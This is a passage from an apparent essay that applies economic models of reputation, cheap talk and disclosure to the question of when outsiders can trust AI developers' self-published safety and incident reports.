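These figures are optimistic because they assume that an opportunist conceals something every quarter, and few would. If an opportunist does so half the time, outsiders need 90 clean quarters at a *q* of 0.1. They also need to keep watching for exposures while they ignore the reports, which they did not do in the earlier version of the game.

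Next, take the developer's choice, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and no last report. As before, outsiders rely on its reports until they discover a concealment, then ignore it for good. One concealment gains it 1 now and loses it a future worth 9 with probability *q*. Honesty is at least as good if 9*q* ≥ 1, so *q* must be at least 1/9, or about 11%. For other discount factors the condition is

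*q* δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

| Exposure rate | Clean quarters needed to lift 1% to 50% | Lowest discount factor at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 0.99 |
| 0 | never | none |

So the risk of exposure can deter concealment even when outsiders learn little about the developer's character. At a *q* of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.9, an opportunist's best strategy can be to report honestly every quarter. Every report is then true, but the developer's reputation never changes because both types have the same record. Outsiders can rely on such a developer even if they believe it is probably an opportunist, but they need to be confident about *q* and about how patient the developer is.

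When exposure is less likely, a smaller temptation is enough to make the developer misreport. If exposure is certain, the developer can resist any extra gain up to 9. The limit falls to 4.5 when *q* is one half and to 1.8 when *q* is 0.2, so a quarter only slightly more tempting than usual can lead it to misreport. For the construction firm, whose future is worth 3, *q* would have to be at least a third even when the temptation is no greater than usual.

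The calculation may make concealment look safer than it is, because it assumes that a secret that survives until the next report will never come out. Former employees can talk years later. If each old secret keeps the same chance of coming out every quarter, the exposure rate needed to deter concealment at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 11% to about 3%. In that case, a developer that has started concealing has good reason to continue, because the first secret may ruin its reputation anyway.

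### When honest reports look false

Checks can also make an honest developer look dishonest. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to company insiders and market gurus whose information is unreliable. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a wrong tip does not prove that the guru lied. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding out.

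Suppose an outside laboratory repeats one of a developer's published evaluations each quarter. An honest result fails to replicate one time in ten, and an exaggerated result fails one time in two. Outsiders initially think it equally likely that the developer is honest or that it always exaggerates. After one failed replication, the probability they assign to its being honest falls from 50% to 17%. Three successes in a row then raise it to 54%. In Sobel's model, the first lie would have permanently destroyed the developer's reputation, but here an opportunist can exaggerate, wait for its reputation to recover, and exaggerate again.

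Benabou and Laroque conclude that restricting trading by insiders may be necessary where honesty is hard to verify. Such restrictions reduce the profit from lying but do not make lies easier to detect.

Harsher punishment is another possible response, but it hurts honest developers. If outsiders permanently stopped relying on a developer after one failed replication, a developer that always told the truth would lose its readers after ten quarters on average. At a discount factor of 0.9, honest reporting would be worth about 5.3 to it in total, compared with 10 if checks never failed a true report.

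*Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) examines a gentler solution. A manager knows something about the company that investors cannot verify, and makes a statement about it. Later, an accounting report gives investors some evidence of whether the statement was true. In a single round, the manager communicates nothing, like the developer in the one-round reporting game. In the repeated game, the manager almost always tells the truth if the manager is patient enough, the accounting report is useful enough for judging the statement, and investors evaluate the manager's record over a long enough period.

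The replication figures illustrate the last condition. If outsiders judge the developer on a single result, they punish an honest one 10% of the time and let an exaggerator escape 50% of the time. If they wait for ten results and punish only if more than two fail, they punish an honest developer 7% of the time and let an exaggerator escape 5% of the time. With twenty results and up to five failures allowed, those rates fall to about 1% and 2%.

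Twenty quarters is five years, a long time to wait before judging an AI developer's honesty. Including more claims in each report would shorten the wait. Best and Quigley make a similar point about financial analysts, who advise many clients at once on different matters. This gives the clients a larger sample each round, so they are less likely to punish an honest analyst for bad luck.

Tolerating some failures also gives the developer an incentive to use up its allowance. Best and Quigley analyse a go-between who collects the adviser's messages, passes on advice and reviews the record after a long, fixed period. The adviser still lies a little, mostly at the beginning of the period because it is impatient. If its audience knew when a period had just begun, they would ignore the advice and the arrangement would collapse, so the go-between has to hide the start date from them. A publicly announced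 five-year review would reveal that date.

Stocken's second condition, which concerns how much the later evidence reveals, is the hardest to meet in AI safety. A company's accounts eventually show whether a profit forecast was right, but comparable evidence may never appear for a claim that a model poses little risk. A large volume of uninformative documents would not satisfy the condition.

Managers can sometimes be credible even without a reputation. *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* (Rahman, 2012) gives the example of a shop that advertises its opening hours. The shop has no reason to lie, because it wants customers to come when it is open. The paper also describes managers who want investors to think the company is profitable and potential competitors to think it isn't. Both audiences read the same statement, so these managers have a reason not to exaggerate in either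 direction. An AI developer that wants customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless may feel some of the same pressure, though it can often claim that the model is both.

*The forward-looking disclosures of corporate managers* presents a later model, also of managers who raise money from a succession of investors. In this model, managers of opaque, profitable firms follow a policy of accurate disclosure, while managers of transparent firms with high disclosure costs make no forward-looking statements. So opacity alone need not make a company dishonest. A profitable firm has a lot to lose if investors stop believing it, but investors must still be able to compare its forecasts with what happened.

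### Promises and reports of fact

Developers also make promises, such as to test every new model before releasing it. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) ask when a player can gain trust simply by keeping its word. In their model, a patient firm meets a new customer each period. It privately learns its costs, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. The honest type chooses its announcements strategically but does what it announced whenever it can. The opportunistic type can announce one thing and do another. Later customers see only whether the firm's actions matched its announcements.

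The main example is a choice of product quality:

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality, costs low** | firm 1, customer 2 | firm −1, customer 0 |
| **High quality, costs high** | firm −1, customer 2 | firm −3, customer 0 |
| **Low quality, at either cost** | firm 2, customer −3 | both 0 |

Costs are low half the time. The firm would like to commit to high quality when costs are low, and to admit to low quality when they are high. It would then earn 1 when costs are low and 0 when they are high, for an average of 0.5. If it always supplied high quality, its average would be 0, because the losses when costs are high would cancel the gains. A reputation for honesty is more useful to this firm than a reputation for quality, because the firm can lower quality when costs are high without deceiving anyone.

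But it may never acquire that reputation. In an earlier working paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) prove a theorem about firms that can always choose any action. In the quality example, the theorem allows an equilibrium in which both types of firm always announce and deliver low quality, and customers never trust them. Customers would take an announcement of high quality as a sign that the firm was an opportunist about to cheat, so neither type makes one, and customers never find out whether they were right. The firm earns 0 no matter how patient it is.

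A little uncertainty about what the firm is able to do removes this equilibrium. Suppose that in some periods the firm can only produce high quality, perhaps because an inspector is visiting. An honest firm will then announce high quality at least occasionally, so customers can no longer treat the announcement as proof of bad intentions. If the firm keeps its word, they can then doubt it only a limited number of times, by the same reasoning as in Wolitzky's argument about surprises. By the main theorem, a sufficiently patient firm earns nearly its commitment payoff, which is what it would get if it could bind itself in advance, in every equilibrium. In the working paper's version of the example, if each period has a 1% chance that only high quality is possible and a 1% chance that only low quality is, a very patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of about 0.46, compared with the ideal 0.5.

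The published version also covers firms that break promises they meant to keep. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, promised its workers a share of its domestic profits in 1992, and losses at its foreign operations then wiped out the surplus. The theorem still holds if the firm nearly always knows, when it makes a promise, what it will be able to do. It also holds if customers receive only a noisy signal of whether the firm kept its word, as long as breaking a promise changes the odds of what they hear. A small exposure rate is enough, but a smaller rate requires a more patient firm. If the exposure rate is zero, customers hear the same thing either way, and the theorem does not apply.

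A promise to test a model fits this framework well. An incident report is different because it describes something that has already happened, which the developer cannot change to match the report. Fudenberg and colleagues chose to study promises partly because facts can be hard to verify afterwards. They also note that a reputation for reporting facts truthfully does not by itself guarantee the commitment payoff. In their example, customers might believe everything the firm says about its costs and still expect low quality.

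The working paper extends the result to reports of quality. The firm chooses how much effort to make, privately observes the quality of the product, and reports it. Customers who come later learn whether past reports were accurate. A patient firm again earns nearly its commitment payoff if any level of quality can follow any level of effort. If quality depends on effort alone, the distrustful equilibrium returns. AI safety testing seems closer to the favourable case, since careful developers sometimes have accidents and careless ones sometimes avoid them. But the extension still requires outsiders to find out whether the reported result was true.

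Giving customers more information does not always help the firm. In the second theorem of the published version, customers see every past announcement and action. If they initially put the chance that the firm is honest at 50% or less, there is an equilibrium in which an opportunist earns 1.75, less than its commitment payoff of nearly 2. The opportunist has to keep its word and also imitate the announcements of honest firms, which may differ from those it would otherwise make because honest firms may have different interests.

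### A reputation for being fairly honest

In these models, the honest type never chooses to lie. Many people would find a company that occasionally distorts the truth more plausible, and their expectations affect what an opportunist can get away with.

Best and Quigley's construction firm would do best to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones. It would then recommend two thirds of its projects, and half of those would be good. A mayor who followed the firm's advice would just break even, while the firm would win approval twice as often as an honest one. Best and Quigley show that repeated dealings alone cannot give the firm this extra profit. A firm that lies about only some of its bad projects must expect the same profit from lying as from telling the truth, so the distrust that follows a lie has to cancel what the lie gained. The resulting cycles of trust and distrust leave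 the firm no better off than honesty would.

The answer changes if the mayors think the firm might be the kind that lies at a fixed, tolerable rate. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) shows that a very patient sender can then earn nearly as much as if it could commit to lying at that rate. If the rate is close to the highest its audience would tolerate, the sender gets almost all the benefit and the audience gains almost nothing from listening.

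Pei (2020, *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*) gets a similar result without assuming that anyone lies at a fixed rate. Every sender would deceive a trusting audience, but some dislike lying more than others. If the news is good a third of the time, an honest sender earns 0.33 per round. A sender that doesn't mind lying can earn up to about 0.64 if its audience thinks it might be one whose dislike of lying offsets 90% of the gain from lying. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, even the senders that dislike lying most sometimes lie, so a sender can rebuild its reputation after the audience catches it lying.

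This suggests that low expectations of safety reporting have a drawback. If outsiders assume that even decent developers sometimes leave out an incident, they cannot treat one omission as proof of bad faith, and an opportunist can take advantage of that.

### Why reputations wear out

An opportunist cannot rely on false alarms to protect its reputation forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, study a long-lived player whose actions others observe only through noise. They assume that every signal is possible after every action, and that someone who saw enough signals could work out from their frequencies how the player was behaving. The player is either committed to one action or is an ordinary player who would not choose that action in equilibrium if the game were played only once. In every equilibrium, if the player is ordinary,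 the others' belief that it is committed falls towards 0 with probability 1.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an opportunistic developer's reputation settled permanently at some level above 0. Outsiders would then have stopped learning from checks, so they must expect an opportunist to behave just like an honest developer. They would therefore rely on every report, whatever the latest check had shown. But then the opportunist would lose nothing by concealing incidents, so it would conceal them, and outsiders would eventually learn from the checks that it was an opportunist.

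The replication example shows why the temptation grows. A failed replication lowers a developer's reputation from 50% to 17%, and outsiders may stop relying on its reports. The same failure lowers a reputation of 99% only to 95%. The drop is even smaller if outsiders expect opportunists to exaggerate only occasionally, but many small lies eventually reveal the developer's type.

Mathevet and colleagues find the same pattern when they compute equilibria in detail. In the sender's best equilibrium, a sender with a very high reputation always lies when it would gain from lying, and its audience still believes it. At lower reputations, the sender randomises between lying and telling the truth, and with rare exceptions it becomes less likely to tell the truth as its reputation improves. They mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that companies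 relax their standards when they are most popular.

This result and Benabou and Laroque's finding that the public never becomes certain someone is a manipulator are both true, though they seem slightly at odds. The public's estimate of the probability that the manipulator is honest can keep shrinking without ever reaching 0.

The result depends on the possibility of false alarms. If checks sometimes miss a concealment but never accuse an honest developer, a single exposure proves that the developer is an opportunist, and outsiders can safely punish it forever. An opportunist may then prefer to stay honest indefinitely, as in the example with an exposure rate of at least 1/9. An auditor that misses half of all concealed incidents could therefore support a lasting reputation, but one that catches nearly all of them could not if it occasionally accuses honest developers. Even certain and accurate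 checks are not always enough. If outsiders think that the good type also lies at random sometimes, a proven lie is inconclusive evidence of bad character, and the reputation will wear out in the same way.

The theorem is about the very long run and sets no date by which the reputation must be gone. In the working-paper version, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) discuss an example in which every equilibrium begins with a long stretch of almost entirely good behaviour if the player is patient enough. The developer's payoff depends mostly on that early stretch. At a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the fortieth quarter contributes only about 1.5% of the value of steady honest reporting. A reputation can therefore be worth nearly its full value to the developer at the start even though it is certain to disappear.

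This harms outsiders who arrive late, because someone who starts reading a company's reports in its fiftieth quarter may not know whether the period of honest reporting has ended. An honest developer has less to fear, because the theorem's predicted collapse applies only to an opportunist's reputation, although false alarms can temporarily damage an honest developer's reputation too.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew uncertainty about a player's type. Other economists have built models in which the type can change at random over time. An AI developer's type might change when it gets a new chief executive or owner. Outsiders could no longer be sure that what they had learned about the company still applied, so even a company with a long record would need to keep showing that it reports honestly.

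## Honest reporting when no report is ever checked

If no one ever checks a report, the exposure rate *q* is 0, and outsiders in the reporting game see the same thing whatever the developer does. An opportunist therefore conceals whenever outsiders rely on it, and its reputation stays at the prior.

With a 1% prior that the developer is honest, outsiders never rely on a report, however patient the developer is and however long the game lasts. They would rely on every report forever if the prior were 60%, but there would be a 40% chance that the developer was deceiving them every quarter without being found out.

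Promises of honesty don't help, just as they didn't in a single round. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the general point for a model in which one side tries to reassure another. If every type of sender wants the same response, messages that don't directly affect payoffs carry no information in equilibrium.

### What outsiders can still count

The running example left out quiet quarters. Once they come in, reports differ, and outsiders can count how many there are of each kind.

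Suppose an incident happens at random in 20% of quarters, and only the developer knows when. Each quarter it publishes either an incident report or an all-clear. Outsiders read the report and then either use the developer's models freely or take burdensome precautions. They use the models freely only if they think the chance of an incident is 10% or less. The developer gains 1 if they use the models freely and 0 if they take precautions.

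Without information, outsiders take precautions every quarter, because a 20% risk is too high. If they could trust the reports, they would use the models freely in the 80% of quarters with an all-clear, and the developer would earn 0.8 on average. But in a single round, an opportunist publishes an all-clear whatever happened, so outsiders don't believe it and the developer earns 0.

Over many rounds, an unbroken run of all-clears starts to look odd. A hundred honest reports should include about 20 incident reports, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. A developer with only 5 is almost four standard deviations below that. An honest developer would have 5 or fewer in about one of every 50,000 sets of 100 reports.

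Smaller omissions are harder to spot. A developer that hides two in every five incidents will publish about 12 incident reports in every 100 reports, but an honest developer would publish 12 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Collecting 100 quarterly reports also takes 25 years. Hiding every incident can be detected sooner, since an honest developer would go five years without an incident report only about 1% of the time.

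An opportunist can pass this test by publishing incident reports as often as an honest developer would. It may even be eager to start, because if opportunists never reported incidents, a single incident report would prove that a developer was honest, and outsiders would believe its all-clears from then on.

But the right total doesn't show that the reports are true. A developer that reports an incident every fifth quarter, whatever has happened, also reports incidents in 20 of 100 quarters. Its all-clears are uninformative, because incidents occur in one in five of the quarters it reports as clear, the same rate as in all quarters.

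### When the right number of reports is enough

In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) ask when a reputation for acting at the right frequency amounts to a reputation for acting in the right circumstances. In their model, a long-lived player receives a private signal each period and then acts. It faces a succession of short-lived opponents, who see its past actions but never its past signals. The player may be strategic, or it may be a type committed to a fixed rule for choosing actions based on signals. If the player is an AI developer, the signal is whether an incident has happened and the action is the report.

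The main example is deterrence. A country wants potential attackers to believe that it fights when attacked and only then, because a threat to fight back doesn't deter anyone who expects the country to fight them anyway. Attackers know how often the country has fought, but not whether anyone had attacked it first. If it fought half the time, it may have been responding to attacks, or it may have been fighting at random. Attackers would hold back in the first case but not in the second.

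Earlier theorems, including Fudenberg and Levine's, guarantee a patient player only what it would earn against the least favourable response that fits the visible record. The record of a country that answers attacks looks just like that of a country that decides by tossing a coin, and attacking the second country is sensible, so the guarantee is close to nothing. In the reporting game it is exactly nothing, because taking precautions is a sensible response to a developer that picks its reports at random.

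Luo and Wolitzky improve on this by asking whether a strategic player would ever choose to act at random. Suppose that a developer has to publish incident reports in 20% of quarters but can choose which quarters. If it hides incidents in a share *k* of all quarters, it must invent incidents in an equal share to keep the total right:

| | Incident (20% of quarters) | No incident (80%) |
|---|---|---|
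| **Incident report** | 20% − *k* | *k* |
| **All-clear** | *k* | 80% − *k* |

Its average payoff rises or falls in proportion to *k*. Full honesty, with *k* at 0, is therefore its single best choice exactly when

payoff from reporting a real incident + payoff from a true all-clear
> payoff from hiding an incident + payoff from inventing one.

This condition does not depend on the base rate because there are as many hidden incidents as invented ones. The base rate matters a great deal elsewhere, since outsiders can use it to estimate how many incident reports to expect.

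Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy *confound-defeating* if it is the single best way for the player to produce its visible frequencies, against any response that opponents might sensibly make to those frequencies. They state this as an optimal transport problem, a type of problem that originally concerned moving piles of earth into holes of fixed sizes at the lowest cost. Here the piles are the quarters with and without incidents, and the holes are the two kinds of report. The developer assigns quarters to reports in whichever way benefits it most, and its strategy is confound-defeating if it is the only solution.

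In the deterrence game, the country gets 1 for staying peaceful when it detects no attack and 0 for fighting back when it detects one. It gets *x* for fighting without provocation and *y* for letting an attack pass. The condition is then *x* + *y* < 1. Suppose the country correctly detects whether someone has attacked 90% of the time, and *y* is 0.3. If *x* is slightly below 0.7, a very patient country is sure to earn at least about 0.9. If *x* is slightly above 0.7 and attackers are almost certain that the country is strategic, it earns only about 0.37. The older theorems guaranteed it about 0.1 in both cases.

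The main theorem applies if opponents think the player might be committed to a confound-defeating strategy and no other committed type produces the same frequencies. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient strategic player then earns nearly as much as it would if opponents knew it followed that strategy, or more.

The proof uses a hypothetical opportunist that copies the honest type forever. Outsiders come to expect incident reports about 20% of the time, since any other forecast would repeatedly prove wrong. They also rule out committed types that would report at other rates. This leaves the honest type and a strategic developer that reports at the same rate.

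A strategic developer in that position would not put its incident reports in the wrong quarters, because it could gain by moving them to the right ones and the record would look just as plausible to outsiders. Outsiders therefore conclude that the reports are close to honest whether the developer is the honest type or the strategic one, and they respond accordingly. As in Wolitzky's argument, the strategic developer can then guarantee itself a minimum payoff by copying the honest type.

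Outsiders may learn very slowly, though. Luo and Wolitzky use a bound on the number of periods in which opponents' forecasts are off by more than a given margin. With a 1% prior and a margin of ten percentage points, the bound is an average of 921 reports, or 230 years of quarterly reporting. Outsiders may learn much faster, since this is only an upper limit. But the theorem concerns players with discount factors arbitrarily close to 1 and guarantees nothing to a developer with a discount factor of 0.9.

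### A small cost of lying

The condition narrowly fails in the reporting game because both sums are 1. Outsiders respond only to the report, so a believed all-clear earns the developer 1 and an incident report earns it 0, whether or not an incident occurred. An opportunist therefore earns the same whichever quarters it reports incidents in, so it may as well choose them at random.

Any small loss from lying breaks the tie. If hiding an incident lowers the developer's payoff by 0.05, the payoffs from the two false reports sum to 0.95, while those from the two true reports still sum to 1. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient sender with a small loss from lying can secure nearly what it would earn by committing to honest reports. If that loss has a weight of 1% in the developer's payoff, the developer can guarantee itself about 0.78, compared with 0.8 under full commitment. *Peace Talk and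 Conflict Traps* contains a similar finding, that an arbitrarily small difference in how much a message lowers different types' payoffs is enough to restore some communication.

Lying must make the developer worse off even if nobody ever discovers the lie, which rules out fines. This could happen because its engineers dislike signing a false report, or because a cover story is hard to keep straight. In Pei's model, senders also dislike lying, and every lie lowers their payoff, even a harmless one. The main results still hold if only lies that hurt the listener lower it.

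The burden must also fall on lying rather than on reporting bad news. If writing up any incident takes a month of staff time, an invented incident takes as much work to report as a real one, so the added work gives the developer no reason to prefer the true report.

Now suppose that reporting a real incident lowers the developer's payoff by an extra 0.5 because victims can sue, while an invented incident has no victims. The two true reports then sum to 0.5 and the two false ones to 0.95, so the condition fails. Luo and Wolitzky's converse covers this case. A strategic player makes any unnoticed swap that would raise its payoff, so an opportunist reports incidents at least as often in quiet quarters as in bad ones. Its all-clears therefore don't reassure outsiders who are nearly certain that they face an opportunist. They take precautions almost all the time, and the developer earns close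 to 0.

Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees the developer's payoff but not its honesty. Outsiders tolerate all-clears as long as no more than 10% of them are false. A developer that could commit to any policy would therefore hide four of every nine incidents. It would publish all-clears in eight ninths of quarters and earn a payoff of 0.89, and outsiders would gain nothing from reading them. If outsiders think the developer might be committed to hiding almost that many incidents, an opportunistic developer can build a reputation for doing so. Mathevet and colleagues found a similar result for senders whose past lies come to light.

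The theorem also requires that no other committed type reports at the same rate as the honest one. Luo and Wolitzky consider this fairly innocuous in communication games, because two different rules would seldom produce exactly the same frequencies. That view seems too optimistic when a company knows what rate outsiders expect and aims for it. Luo and Wolitzky also extend the theorem to cases where the rates match, with a guarantee that depends on how much more plausible the honest type is than its imitators.

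For example, suppose outsiders think that, among committed types that report incidents 20% of the time, 90% are honest and 10% choose their reports at random. The developer's guarantee then falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If outsiders think only half are honest, it falls to 0.

### Rationing the all-clears

Outsiders can also use frequencies without believing that anyone is committed to honesty. *Dynamic Sender-Receiver Games* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2012) studies a sender who sees a changing state and advises a receiver in each period. The receiver never learns the past states or its own past payoffs, but it knows how often each state occurs in the long run.

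In the leading example, two states are equally likely, and the sender always wants the receiver to choose "right". The receiver wants to match its action to the state. In a single round, it ignores the sender. In the repeated game, it can divide time into long blocks and ration the sender's messages. It follows the messages until the sender has used one of them in more than half the block's rounds, and then it takes the other action until the block ends. A sender that says "right" too often early in a block therefore gets "left" for the rest of it, perhaps when this hurts it more.

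In the reporting game, this would mean that outsiders accept 80 all-clears in each block of 100 quarters. Once the developer has used them up, outsiders take precautions for the rest of the block. If the developer uses an all-clear to hide an incident, it has one fewer for quiet quarters.

Honest developers would sometimes run out of all-clears too, because the number of incidents varies by chance. In a block of 100 quarters, the number typically differs from 20 by about three. This variation matters less in longer blocks, but those require more patience, because an impatient developer would use up its all-clears early.

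Renault and colleagues reach the same condition as Luo and Wolitzky: with two states, the unweighted sum of the sender's payoffs from telling the truth in each state must exceed the sum from lying in each. Their conclusion is weaker in that very patient players *can* communicate honestly most of the time, but the equilibrium in which nobody listens still exists. Luo and Wolitzky's guarantee holds in every equilibrium, but it requires outsiders to believe that the sender might be an honest type.

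The order of the reports may reveal lies that their number does not. Incidents may come in clusters, for example, and a developer that invents them may space them too evenly. Renault and colleagues prove that, with only two states, checking the order adds nothing when the players are very patient. With more states, it can help. In one example, five states are arranged in a circle, and the state moves one step each period. The sender would like to swap two neighbouring states in its reports. The swap leaves the frequencies unchanged, but it eventually produces an impossible jump. If the gain from swapping is moderate, the threat of being ignored after such a jump keeps the sender truthful.

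*Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) uses a model with no time dimension, in which a sender grades a large number of items at once. The audience sees how many items received each grade but not how the sender assigned the grades. The paper's two examples show how much depends on the sender's payoffs.

A used-car dealer has 100 cars, of which 30 are good. Buyers will buy a car only if it has at least an even chance of being good. The dealer gets 2 for any car sold, 1 for keeping a good car and 0 for keeping a bad one. The dealer would like to promise a test that passes all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, so that a car that passes has exactly an even chance of being good. But once buyers trusted the test, the dealer would fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The dealer would still pass and sell 60 cars, but would now keep all the good ones. Buyers foresee this, so they won't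 buy any car, whatever test the dealer promises.

A school grades 100 students, 30 of them able, for employers with the same standards. The school gains 2 if an able student finds a job, 1 if a weaker student does and 0 if a student doesn't. It would lose 1 by giving an able student's pass to a weaker student, so employers can trust a policy of passing the 30 able students and 30 others, even though they never see how the school decides.

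In the two-by-two sums, the dealer gets 2 from honest grades (2 + 0) and 3 from swapped ones (1 + 2), while the school gets 2 from honest grades and 1 from swapped ones. Lin and Liu show that with more than two kinds of item, the sender must have nothing to gain from swapping pairs or from longer rotations, such as reporting a grave incident as minor, a minor one as moderate and a moderate one as grave.

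A sender who cares only about the audience's response, not the underlying state, is indifferent to every swap. Lin and Liu treat any policy as credible in that case, because no swap benefits the sender. Luo and Wolitzky want a guarantee in every equilibrium and cannot count on an indifferent sender to tell the truth, so they assume that lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff.

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, assume that even less information is available. Both the quality of the expert's advice and the extent to which the decision maker follows it stay private. Some cooperation is still possible because the relationship can improve or deteriorate depending on what the expert says. They prove that this relationship is equivalent to a cheap-talk game in which the expert can also destroy a limited amount of its own payoff. For instance, a developer's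 all-clear might be more believable if publishing it used up some of the developer's future goodwill.

### Will outsiders really stop listening?

Several of these arrangements depend on a threat to end communication for good. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that people would carry it out. Their example is a politician who depends on a single well-informed official. If the official lies, the politician could refuse ever to listen again, but that would leave both worse off, and they could instead talk about starting afresh.

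In equilibria where the two sides never reach a point at which both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan, the listener can never get close to its ideal of hearing the whole truth and using it entirely for its own benefit. The sender tells the truth, and the listener compromises by sometimes doing what the sender wants.

Suppose the listener gains 1 when its action suits the state and 0 otherwise, and the sender dislikes precautions in every state. If incidents happen 20% of the time, a listener with no information gets 0.8 by never taking precautions, and one that learns the full truth and acts on it gets 1. Kivinen and Kuzmics's formula puts the most the listener can get without inviting renegotiation at about 0.91, which it gets by taking precautions after only 56% of the incidents the sender reports.

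Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the players later learn whether each message was true, which outsiders here never do. But they note that the step behind the upper limit still works when players observe less. Customers who depend on a developer's models are in much the same position as the politician. They may find it hard to stop listening, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to be honest. But customers may need to go easy on some reported incidents if they want to hear about them at all.

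### The base-rate problem

None of these papers discusses safety reports from AI developers. Their results are hard to apply to such reports because it is unclear how many incidents outsiders should expect.

In the models by Luo and Wolitzky, by Pei, by Renault and colleagues, and by Lin and Liu, receivers know how often each state occurs. But nobody outside an AI company knows how often its models cause reportable incidents. A developer that publishes 10 incident reports in 100 quarters may be honest and have a base rate of 10%, or it may have a base rate of 20% and hide half its incidents. Both would produce the same record, and a longer record would only give a more precise estimate of the rate of *reported* incidents.

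This also changes the developer's incentives. In the models, a low count of incident reports is a warning sign. When outsiders don't know the base rate, a low count may instead persuade them that the developer is unusually careful. An opportunist then has reason to publish fewer reports than it should, rather than match the honest type's frequency.

Comparing developers' reports does little to reveal underreporting. If all developers hide half their incidents, the reported industry average is also half the true one, and a company that starts reporting every incident will look twice as dangerous as equally safe rivals. Outsiders could estimate the true rate by examining a random sample of a developer's internal records, but that would be a check on its reports, which this section assumes never happens.

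If outsiders get the base rate wrong, their quota will be wrong too. If they expect 20 incidents in 100 quarters and the true number is 10, they will disbelieve ten true all-clears from an honest developer, unless it invents ten incidents. If the true number is 30, the developer can hide ten without arousing suspicion. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) measure how sensitive quotas, such as mandatory grading curves, are to such errors. They also prove that, without payments, no other mechanism guarantees a tighter limit on wrong decisions than the quota does. In an earlier version, *Linking Mechanisms*, they wrote that whoever sets the quota needs precise knowledge of the environment.

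The base rate also changes, partly because of what the developer does. In Luo and Wolitzky's communication games, the state is drawn at random from the same distribution every period. In their deterrence game, an opponent's choices can affect the signal, but the long-lived player's own choices cannot. Renault and colleagues let one period's state influence the next but keep the long-run frequencies fixed. An AI developer can change those frequencies by releasing a more capable model, improving its safeguards or searching less thoroughly for incidents.

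If a developer goes from reporting incidents in 20 of every 100 quarters to reporting them in 10, outsiders cannot tell whether its models have become safer or its reports less honest. A fixed quota of 20 reports would penalise improvement, because a developer that halved its incidents would still have to report 20, and outsiders would take precautions in ten safe quarters.

A developer can also reach the expected number by reporting trivial faults and hiding grave ones. This would be possible even if everyone knew the base rate and it never changed. Here the assumption that fails is the one about payoffs. Because outsiders' responses to the reports cancel out of the two sums, the condition for honest reporting reduces to

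cost of hiding a real incident + cost of inventing one
> extra cost of reporting a real incident instead of an invented one.

Inventing an incident costs a developer almost nothing, because describing a trivial fault as an incident is hardly a lie. Reporting a grave incident may carry a large extra cost because, as Hoefer observed, a good incident report is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. If so, the small cost of lying that was enough in the cheap-talk game is far too small here. The developer resembles the used-car dealer more than the school, since it gains most by hiding the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about. Legal protection for companies that report would help by reducing the extra cost of reporting a grave incident.

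Outsiders would read the reports as well as count them, and they might notice that all twenty were trivial. To judge whether that was suspicious, they would need to know how many incidents to expect at each level of severity. Grave incidents are the hardest to count because they are rare. If one happens in 1% of quarters, an honest developer has a 37% chance of reporting none in 100 quarters. Outsiders would have to wait about 300 quarters, or 75 years, before a complete absence of grave reports became suspicious at the usual 5% level.

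## Silence, deleted records and doubt about what would come to light

A developer can mislead outsiders without writing anything false, by leaving out a safety test whose result it dislikes. If outsiders never knew about the test, anyone who checks the developer's report later will find no false statement in it. Economists were at first surprisingly optimistic about such omissions, but their optimism depends on what outsiders know about the evidence a company holds.

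### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100. They know the seller has counted the apples, and anyone can count them after the sale. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie. If it says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If it says nothing, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number.

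The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose developers have tested their models, every score between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and each developer can prove its score by releasing its logs. If outsiders assumed that silent developers had an average score of 0.5, every developer above 0.5 would publish. The silent ones would then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, and so on until only developers with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and unlike the unravelling of trust before a known last report, it encourages honesty.

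The argument also works when the seller has no reputation to protect. Grossman assumes that the seller will never meet the buyer again, to make the temptation to stay silent as strong as possible. If the argument holds, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that it is very unfavourable, and the salesman reveals everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports only the most favourable data. A developer that can run an evaluation many times could do the same. If luck spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten runs will average 0.91. That score will impress an outsider who thinks there was only one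 run, though it should not impress anyone who knows about all ten.

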